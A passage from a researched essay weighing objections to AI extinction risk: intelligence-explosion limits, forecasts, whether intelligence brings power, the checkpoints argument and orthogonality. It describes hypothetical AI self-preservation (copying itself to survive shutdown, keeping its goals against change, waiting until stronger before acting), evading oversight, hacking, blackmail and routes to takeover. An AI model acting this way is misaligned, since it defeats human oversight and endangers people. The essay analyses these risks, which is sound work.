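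A model that only imitated people might well stop near the human level. But developers now follow this *pretraining* with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever works. This second stage has no built-in human limit, as AlphaGo Zero showed at Go. The proof of the local smoothing conjecture also makes a general ceiling hard to defend, because OpenAI's models found a proof that excellent mathematicians had sought for decades. There is also no obvious reason for a ceiling at the human level, since data centres aren't restricted to the brain's 20 or so watts or to a size that fits through a birth canal.

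AI could still have lower ceilings in particular fields. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can quickly tell success from failure, as in Go or formal proofs. Diplomacy and business strategy offer few such signals. Epoch AI found that capabilities accelerated around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. However, it found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such settings. If so, AI may improve quickly at whatever companies train it to do and more slowly elsewhere.

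### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes the most developed case for slower progress. He disputes the *intelligence explosion*, Good's idea that machines able to improve themselves would quickly become far more intelligent than humans. He does not claim that superintelligence is impossible, and he grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence.

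He begins with how much growth the idea requires. If AI's intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Things that grow very fast for a while often slow down. A famous 1960 model of world population correctly described the growth as accelerating, but it implied that the population would become infinite by 2026.

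Thorstad thinks that a claim of such rapid and sustained growth needs extraordinary evidence. He also gives four reasons to expect growth to slow:

- *Good ideas become harder to find.* Researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it led to less than one. AI researchers would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries would be gone whoever was looking.
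- *Bottlenecks.* If AI could speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but couldn't speed up the rest, the whole process would become at most ten times faster.
- *Physical limits.* Mines, power supplies and chip factories take time to build, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- *Weak returns to computing power.* In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

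The main question is whether returns diminish as AI improves itself. Chalmers defends the *proportionality thesis*, that whenever intelligence increases, the ability to design intelligent machines increases in proportion. For example, suppose the first round of self-improvement adds 10 points of ability. If each later round adds 90% as much as the one before, the total gain will never exceed 100 points, but if each adds 110% as much, the total will grow without limit.

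Chalmers supports his thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He argues that their design abilities differed fairly little but that what they designed differed greatly, since Turing's work led to the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent machines.

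Bostrom defines the speed of AI improvement as the design effort that goes into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. He expects the effort to be high and the difficulty to be low. One of his examples is that an AI trained on a small database would improve if it could study the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds this plausible, but he sees no reason to think such improvements would be powerful enough, or continue long enough, to produce an intelligence explosion.

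Thorstad's reasons are persuasive against the prediction of near-infinite intelligence in 18 months, but less so against milder predictions. His bottleneck example still allows a tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of AI research into a year. That could be too fast for governments and safety researchers to keep up with, even if progress slowed afterwards.

His point about weak returns also depends on the unit of measurement. On the Elo scale for chess ratings, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Linear growth in the rating is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. The doubts about measuring intelligence make it harder to argue against an explosion as well as for one.

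### Danger without superintelligence

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think AI could threaten our existence even if no AI ever becomes much more capable than a talented human, through what they call "supernumerosity". They imagine millions of human-level AI systems controlling weapons systems and large parts of the economy, and think strategic competition between these systems and people could end in destruction. Once a company has built one such system, it can make copies as fast as it can find the computers to run them.

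Because of this reply, someone who objects only to superintelligence must also argue that AI will stay below the human level, or that a very large number of human-level systems could not defeat us. The second option is power doubt, which needs its own defence. But millions of human-level systems would have less of an advantage over us than the superintelligence MIRI describes, so a proponent who relies on their numbers needs a fuller argument at step 4.

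Some critics, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, doubt that larger language models will ever plan well and think that AGI will require fundamentally new designs. This may be a good reason to expect AGI later, but Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are considering the next few thousand years, and they suggest that such objections are more relevant to the next few decades.

### Whether progress has stalled

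Many people have predicted that AI companies would soon get little benefit from training larger models on more data. We can now test part of this prediction, because OpenAI published the *pretraining loss* of its models in November 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Sceptics who thought OpenAI's pretraining had stalled in that period were therefore close to the truth, but AI progress had not stalled. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does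 not capture, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A stall in one source of progress is therefore weak evidence of an overall stall if developers can switch to another source.

Progress in pretraining then recovered. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluation group METR, that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Raschka (2026) sees support in OpenAI's figures for the claim in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

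It is less clear that the faster pace will last. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and then applied two years of human research and unused computing power all at once. This would produce a sudden drop even if AI had contributed little to the research. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Mowshowitz cites, is concerned that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Two broader indexes of capability show no matching change in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a METR research note. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. These doubts are about whether progress has sped up, and none suggests that it has stopped.

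The likelihood of an intelligence explosion depends largely on how much AI speeds up AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success varied widely between tasks. They failed 75% of the complex tasks that involved writing code to run models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

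This unevenness supports Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. If agents monitor training very well but cannot write an essential piece of code, the research still has to wait for a person to write it. OpenAI acknowledged in a September report that AI research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress probably won't keep up with its measures of researchers' activity.

Data could be another bottleneck. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training about 12 times more efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the same is true of much larger models, an AI that was very good at designing models would be working on the smaller source of improvement, though it might also learn to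 produce better data.

The most direct estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, although it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot properly check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

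Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025, but perhaps only because reinforcement learning gave it the same benefit OpenAI had got a year earlier. The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's rate roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that AI agents were then still too weak to be the cause. If Anthropic's speed-up had the same cause as OpenAI's, each company has had one speed-up, and we have less reason to expect another.

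Even if METR is right, a doubling is compatible with Thorstad's view, since he accepts that growth can be fast for a time. Several more doublings in quick succession would be much harder for him to explain.

### Tests on real work

Many tests of AI make it look better at ordinary work than it is, for several reasons that Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Test designers often compare a model with earlier models rather than with people, they prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train their models for the tests. Epoch AI therefore gave models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standard it sets for its staff. The best models averaged 65% in October.

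*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that in a second round in November, none of six recent models met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they had trouble picking out the key findings.

These weaknesses are close to what people mean when they say AI lacks common sense or judgement. The results show that excellent performance in mathematics doesn't automatically carry over to office work, and they are evidence against the idea that AI can already replace skilled professionals. They don't show that the gap is permanent, and the best average rose from 65% to 82% within a month, although two rounds are too few to establish a trend.

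### When it might arrive

People have been badly wrong about AI in both directions. In 1965, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Dreyfus scorned early chess programs, and in 1967 he lost a game to one. These mistakes are a reason to distrust confident predictions about AI, but they don't show which of today's predictions is wrong.

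Current forecasts still differ enormously. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects advanced AI very soon. In its November 2026 forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all say that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

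For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) said 2047.

The AI Futures Project sets a higher standard by comparing AI with top experts, but the panel's milestone requires success in every occupation, so one difficult occupation could delay it for years. The panel also answered in April and May, before OpenAI published its loss figures and METR assessed Anthropic. These differences probably explain only part of the roughly twenty-year gap.

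The earlier forecast depends heavily on the recent acceleration. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as their biggest source of evidence, and most of the material behind that report is secret. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they now infer from the report. Either AI research is accelerating much faster than they expected, or METR's estimate is too high. One of their simpler methods still predicts a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 without assuming that automation will speed up progress, but it assumes that the recent pace will continue, which nostalgebraist gives us reason to doubt.

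In their scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagined superhuman AI arriving in 2027. They considered that the single most likely year, although their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The scenario's pace was too fast, but a forecast of no significant progress would have been much less accurate. The forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. For example, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

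Given the evidence, it is reasonable to doubt that superintelligence will arrive in the next year or two, and more reasonable to doubt that an intelligence explosion would continue through many rounds of self-improvement. Confidence that superintelligence is many decades away is much harder to justify. Even the panel's median dates are only a little over twenty years from now, and half of the superforecasters gave a date of 2047 or earlier.

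## The view that superior intelligence would not bring the power to destroy humanity

Even if superintelligence arrives fairly soon, people who hold this view think it might fail to defeat humanity, because power requires money, machinery, allies and permission as well as intelligence.

The strength of this objection depends on what the AI would have to do. Humans have killed very large numbers of people with simple tools, so it is hard to argue that a superintelligence could not. Killing everyone is much harder, and a person can consistently think that an AI could kill a billion people but never the last thousand. Taking control of the world might require no killing, but the AI would need either many people to obey it or machines that could replace them.

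### Where human power comes from

Grace disputes an argument often made in introductions to AI risk, that humans dominate other species because we are more intelligent, and that something more intelligent would therefore dominate us. She thinks this misunderstands human success. She compares Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is no cleverer than Alice, but he benefits from the discoveries of millions of people, and from banks and communication networks that let strangers cooperate.

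If Grace is right, an AI somewhat more intelligent than any human should not be able to outdo human society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of the century, working on it. Among living people, greater intelligence also seems to bring only modestly more power. Grace cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and she observes that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world".

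On this account, much of a person's power comes from having a job, property, legal rights and people who listen, and humans could refuse to give AI systems most of these. If the money an AI earns goes to the company that owns it, the AI can't save it to fund a takeover. Employers may also prefer a person with good software to an autonomous AI whose values they can't check. In some tasks, even a more intelligent system couldn't do much better than humans already do. Grace suspects, for example, that AI won't predict the weather much further ahead than humans can, because weather is chaotic.

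These are good reasons to doubt that a single AI slightly cleverer than us could take over the world in a week, but they are weaker against many AI systems working together. Grace herself guesses that AI will be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating, the abilities she credits for human dominance. She thinks the outcome probably depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total. They probably couldn't take over if all of them together were slightly more capable than von Neumann, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilisations.

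We can also learn little about an AI far outside the human range of ability from comparing people of different IQs, even if that range is wide. Grace argues that human abilities vary more than we might assume, since AI needed about four decades to progress from amateur to world-champion chess.

Grace also points out that people will have AI tools of their own, so we should compare an autonomous AI with a human who uses the latest software. A commenter on her post replies that if AI is better than a human, two AI systems should do better than a human paired with an AI. This seems right for fast work such as trading or cyberattacks, but it is less convincing for decisions that people make slowly and have the legal authority to make.

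### Capability and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a related view from the history of technology. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" despite their enormous effects. They think the important question is how much power AI gives, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that intelligence matters only so far as it brings that power.

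Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is that a long series of steps separates a new AI capability from its effects on society. Developers have to turn a model into a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change, and each step takes time. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous costs of failing to modernise it.

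"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a brilliant AI can't give itself legal authority over a hospital. The paper does not claim that AI capabilities will stop improving, but it predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

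*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project forecasters behind *AI 2027*, argues that the most aggressive users determine the speed of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious ones. Hospitals have been slow to adopt AI tools that predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without their hospitals formally adopting it. In the *AI 2027* scenario, adoption matters most in AI companies, government and the military, so hospitals and air traffic controllers could take decades to catch up without affecting the outcome much.

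The AI Futures Project also sees no reason to think that today's best humans have reached the limit of forecasting or persuasion. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed as good as forecasters could get, but researchers later identified superforecasters who did better, and then found ways to combine their judgements. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that biology has never fixed human ability, which grows with our tools, including AI. They therefore expect teams of people to improve as the tools do.

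Surveys of how many people use AI do not settle the dispute about power. A doctor who asks ChatGPT for a second opinion still decides on the treatment. An AI gains power of its own only if people let it act without checking its decisions, or if it finds a way to act without their permission. Fast adoption makes both more likely, but the surveys do not measure either.

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor did not think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because of limits outside the system. They have since qualified their view. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still defends the framework, but only until some discontinuity occurs, and he names recursive self-improvement as a possible one. He also says we should take self-improvement seriously, although he denies that any breakthrough in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. Many people who fear extinction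 expect this kind of discontinuity, so the framework may not apply to the scenario that worries them.

The other qualification is that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before causing harm, as *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, acknowledges. The danger from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society prepares. The essay is about people who misuse AI, but a hostile AI would be an attacker too. Slow adoption therefore protects better against mass unemployment than against an AI that is trying to hurt us.

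### Experiments, materials and robots

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that new knowledge in science and social science often requires experiments on people or organisations, from drug trials to tests of economic policies, and that societies will limit how fast AI can run these. They point to self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop because each improvement had to be reasonably safe before developers could test it more widely. By contrast, the game-playing program AlphaZero took hours to master its games because it could practise against itself in a simulation.

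The AI Futures Project replies that human teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, self-driving cars took so long to develop because AI learned too little from each mile, and future systems may learn much more from the same amount of experience. This is a good objection to assuming that future AI must learn as slowly as self-driving cars did. But a better learner still needs some experience. If a drug causes harm only after five years, a very clever scientist may predict the harm from other evidence, but she can't observe it any sooner.

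An AI also needs a way to act in the physical world. At present it mostly relies on people to run laboratories, mines and factories, though this may change. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, describes ENPIRE, software from NVIDIA researchers that lets robots repeatedly run experiments and act on the results, as AI agents already do on computers. Clark calls it a crude form of self-improvement and thinks it gives an early idea of how a superintelligence might use robots to act in the physical world. ENPIRE weakens the claim that AI can experiment only through people, but it does not come close to enabling robots to maintain the power stations and chip factories an AI depends on.

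Some critics also base their argument on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn from working with others and rarely write down. Grace suggests that AI systems may lack some of this knowledge, although she thinks they could probably acquire it if people gave them the same opportunities that humans have. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments may create a false sense of security if they count on tacit knowledge as a barrier to biological weapons. Their warning mainly concerns people who use AI to cause harm, but it also gives some reason to doubt that an AI's human helpers would lack the necessary skill.

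### Rival AI systems

A superintelligence might also face other AI systems that are nearly as capable. Banks could use AI to detect fraud by AI, and armies could use it to defend their networks. Grace imagines "incredible virtual prosecutors" facing equally impressive virtual defence lawyers, leaving the legal system much as it was. If AI systems balanced each other in this way in every field, no single one could overpower the rest.

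However, competition between AI systems doesn't necessarily protect people. When Britain and France fought for control of North America in the eighteenth century, some Native American nations gained for a while by playing the two off against each other, but the rivalry did not stop Europeans from taking most of the continent. Similarly, AI systems with different goals might compete with each other and still agree that humans should have less.

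Rival AI systems may also be less independent than rival countries. A few companies make the leading models, and each can run a huge number of copies of one model. If that model has a dangerous goal, the copies may share it. Even a trustworthy AI would need enough time and resources to stop an attack, and it might not have them if attacking is easier than defending.

The argument from rivals works best when several AI systems have similar power and at least some of them reliably protect people. The second condition depends largely on alignment, so anyone who relies on friendly AI to stop hostile AI has to explain why some systems will be friendly.

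### The checkpoints argument

Many people's first reaction to the idea of a hostile AI is that we would see it coming and stop it. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. They reconstruct it from public remarks, accepting for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible and could have goals that conflict with ours. In slightly simplified form, it runs:

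1. A superintelligent AI would have to pass several checkpoints before it could threaten humanity.
2. These include people's decisions to build it, to give up control of the resources it needs, to automate the whole economy, and to give it access to weapons of mass destruction. They also include people's chance to switch it off.
3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.
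4. Therefore, people can prevent a superintelligence from destroying humanity by making good decisions at these points.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people can choose not to create a dangerous AI in the first place. His advice about a malevolent and unstoppable "Doomsday Computer" is "don't build one". Blake Richards and his co-authors argue that an AI would need people to supply electricity, make chips and build data centres. They therefore expect it to preserve humanity, which would be "as fundamental to AI's existence as oxygen-producing plants are to ours". Only a fully automated economy would end this dependence, and people could reconsider at many points before creating one. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn off the computers. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk,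 although he was mainly worried about people misusing it.

Swoboda and colleagues have little confidence in the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists. By definition, it would be far better than people at planning and persuasion. It might make money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion, or hack into weapons systems. It could copy itself to many places to survive a shutdown. If it had become part of the power grid and the banking system, switching it off could do enormous damage, and it could threaten further damage.

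Swoboda and colleagues think the decision whether to build a superintelligence is a more promising checkpoint than the later ones, because at that stage no superintelligence is working against us. But they don't think we can count on it. People would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and then cooperate to stop everyone from building it. New models have surprised their developers with unexpected abilities, and developers understand little about how the models work inside. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that campaigners requested in 2023.

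The case against the later checkpoints partly assumes that superior intelligence brings great power, which people who hold this view deny. Someone who thinks intelligence has limited practical value won't accept that a superintelligence could manipulate whole populations just because it has excellent social skills. If AI improves gradually, people might also catch a dangerous system when it is clever enough to cause trouble but not clever enough to escape. That would give them useful practice in dealing with such systems, though a system that understood its position might wait until it was stronger before causing trouble.

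The argument from dependence has the opposite weakness, because it explains why an AI would want to keep people alive while it needs them but not what would happen once robots can do the same work. Dependence also gives an AI that wants to survive a reason to help automate the economy. Companies want automation anyway, so each step may look like ordinary economic progress.

### Weaknesses in cryptography and software

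The claim that advanced AI could get past digital defences is an easier part of this case against the later checkpoints to test. Mathematical insight alone can break some of these defences. In 2022 the mathematicians Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a method of exchanging encryption keys designed to withstand quantum computers. SIKE had been a candidate for a US standard since 2017. The attack broke its lowest security level in about an hour on a single processor core.

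Castryck and Decru found the weakness in the SIDH key exchange protocol without AI. But they needed no laboratory, army or permission, so an AI that does original mathematics might make a similar discovery.

AI has already found flaws in ordinary software. In 2024, Google's AI agent Big Sleep discovered an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the developers fixed it before it reached an official release. AI can also disrupt computer systems without attacking them. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted another weekly rise in cyber incidents in November. Most were accompanied by assurances that there had been no attack, and the explanations included AI overloading a system and urgent repairs crashing one.

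These results make it unwise to rely on a password or an encrypted connection to contain a very capable AI. Models have also broken into real outside systems during tests. An AI that could read private messages or forge a digital signature might steal money, blackmail officials or give false orders, and could in this way get people to carry out physical actions for it.

To control anything physical, an intruder who finds a weakness still has to turn it into a working attack, reach the right system, and keep control after the owners notice. Some equipment has no internet connection, and some has a manual switch. Cryptography also suits AI unusually well, because a model can do the work without a laboratory and check many of its results quickly, so success there wouldn't show that AI could run a factory or win a war.

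The same discoveries can help defenders. SQLite's developers could repair the flaw because Google told them about it, but a hostile AI would not warn anyone about flaws it found. Whether AI makes digital systems safer overall depends on who finds the weaknesses first and how quickly users install the repairs.

### Killing many, killing everyone and taking control

The most direct attempt to find out whether AI could cause extinction is a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They tried to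 disprove this by examining how an AI might use nuclear weapons, diseases or changes to the climate. They asked whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would try.

The team concluded that some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. It considered disease a plausible extinction threat, but a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. An AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would leave some habitable places, but the team thought that deliberate, large-scale production of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

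Vermeer's team also identified four things an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing
- the ability to continue without human support after society began to collapse

Vermeer thinks an AI would need all four of these to succeed. He also considers it plausible that someone could create such an AI, perhaps unintentionally. The Sociable, an online news site, summarises the RAND report as finding that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own but could cause considerable devastation if people gave it the instructions, access and authority to do so.

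The study gives power doubters good support on nuclear war, which many people assume would kill everyone. It doesn't support the stronger claim that extinction is beyond an AI's reach, since the team could not rule out two routes. It also examined familiar threats, and a superintelligence might discover others. Our large, scattered population doesn't guarantee survival either. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, notes that some past natural cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened today.

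The requirement that an AI aim at extinction is also open to question. It is reasonable for the scenarios RAND studied, because killing the last survivors of a plague, for example, would take deliberate effort. But in some of MIRI's scenarios, people die as a side effect when an AI covers the planet with machinery for another purpose. The AI would need enormous industrial power to do this, so someone who doubts that intelligence brings such power can still object that it would never get that far.

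RAND's calculations about warheads and pathogens don't address whether an AI could take control without killing people. Dictators rule millions of people without being able to overpower them all, because enough soldiers and officials obey. An AI might gain a similar position if governments and companies gradually let it make their decisions, or if it helped a small group seize power and then controlled that group. Mowshowitz wrote in November that AI capable of overthrowing governments might or might not arrive within a year. Grace, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the best defences against this kind of takeover, which are to deny AI systems money, legal rights and authority. These defences are strong against an AI that nobody trusts, but much weaker if the AI has been useful for years.

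Control would also make extinction easier. In RAND's disease scenario, the main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves. An AI that already governed the world could prevent this and would have no need to hurry.

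## The view that AI would have no motive to harm humanity

An AI that could kill everyone might never do so. Some people expect a superintelligence to be morally good. Others think of AI as a tool that wants nothing, and others think an AI could pursue most goals without hurting anyone.

Much of the dispute comes from confusing two claims. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a very intelligent mind could have almost any goal. The argument for extinction risk needs the claim that the methods people actually use to build AI are likely to produce a mind with dangerous goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers for a "switcheroo" in which they defend the first claim and then rely on the second, even though a possible outcome may be very unlikely. The first claim is still worth defending, because if it is true, intelligence alone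 doesn't guarantee goodness.

### Whether intelligence brings moral goodness

Suppose that moral truths exist, and that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover them much as it discovers mathematics. It might then act on them and leave us unharmed. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, identifies three assumptions behind this hope:

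- *Moral realism*: there is an objectively true morality.
- *Moral cognitivism*, in the form the hope requires: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what that morality is.
- *Moral internalism*, again in a strong form: any such agent that knows the true morality will act on it.

Philosophers dispute all three premises, and the argument fails if any one of them is false. For example, an AI that cares only about winning at Go might learn that killing humans violates the Ten Commandments without changing its behavior, because the commandments have nothing to do with Go.

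The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs move people to act only when combined with a desire. If he was right, learning a moral truth would not be enough to change an AI's behaviour. But Bostrom's argument doesn't require this view. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate on their own, an AI might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

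Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational, but the man could still be a brilliant planner. Bostrom argues that an AI could likewise lack whatever faculty a mind needs to grasp moral truths and still be excellent at achieving its goals.

This reply defends the possibility of a dangerous superintelligence but gives little idea of how likely one is. If moral truths motivate everyone who fully understands them, a dangerous superintelligence would have to lack that understanding, and we don't know whether the systems people build would lack it. Häggström is sceptical of the three assumptions taken together but does not rule them out. He concludes that they lower the risk without bringing it to zero, and he estimates the risk over the next hundred years at around 10%.

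He also describes a middle position, which he credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong. An AI that reflects on its goals might end up at one of a limited number of endpoints, some good for us and some bad. Developers would then have to start it close enough to a good endpoint to reach it.

Even an AI that discovered the true morality might not spare us. If that morality requires maximizing pleasure, a perfectly moral AI might turn our bodies into something that feels more pleasure per kilogram, a possibility Bostrom discusses in *Superintelligence*.

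### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for AI risk relies on an ambiguity. In steps, their argument is:

1. The case has two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
2. The premise about control is plausible if "intelligence" means *general* intelligence, the full range of human mental abilities and more.
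3. The premise about goals is plausible if "intelligence" means *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal.
4. An argument that changes the meaning of a word between its premises is invalid.
5. If we use the general sense throughout, the premise about goals becomes doubtful. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a superintelligence should be able to as well.
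6. If we use the instrumental sense throughout, the premise about control becomes doubtful. Existing programs play Go better than any human and threaten nobody, because they never consider anything beyond the board.
7. No single sense makes both premises true, so the argument is unsound.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. To be dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing its opponents would improve its chances. They ask why a program that can reason beyond the game in this way couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

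Häggström answers that the program could consider this idea but would reject it. An AI needs a standard to judge whether a goal is worth keeping, and the standard it has is its present goal. If an AI whose only goal is paperclips considers caring about ecosystems instead, it will choose whichever option leads to more paperclips. That usually means keeping its goal, but there are exceptions. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI changed its goal, and offer it a huge number of paperclips if it agreed.

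Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes a related assumption, that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. The paper argues that an agent that has dropped a goal is not failing to pursue any goal it still has. That seems right, but an AI deciding whether to drop its goal can foresee that doing so will mean fewer paperclips later, which may be enough to deter it.

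In one of Müller and Cannon's own examples, an adult playing chess with a young child may let the child win after reflecting that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. But she can reach this conclusion only because she already cares about the child's enjoyment. Reflection helped her weigh values she already had, and it is much less clear that it could give her an entirely new one.

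Whether a reflective AI would abandon a harmful goal therefore depends on what other values it has. An AI that has learned from human writing may have many, which makes a pure paperclip maximiser unlikely, though it cannot safely be ruled out. Müller and Cannon accept that AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

### AI as a tool without drives

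We don't usually worry about what our tools want. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks why a superintelligence couldn't play chess, manage your finances and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of them. He calls this a fair concern but sets it aside to examine what would follow if the system did have desires.

Part of the disagreement is only about the word "want". A system could avoid being shut down without fearing death, so Bostrom avoids the word "drives" when discussing AI. Most people have no drive to fill in their tax returns, for example, but they do it because the consequences of not filing would disrupt the rest of their lives.

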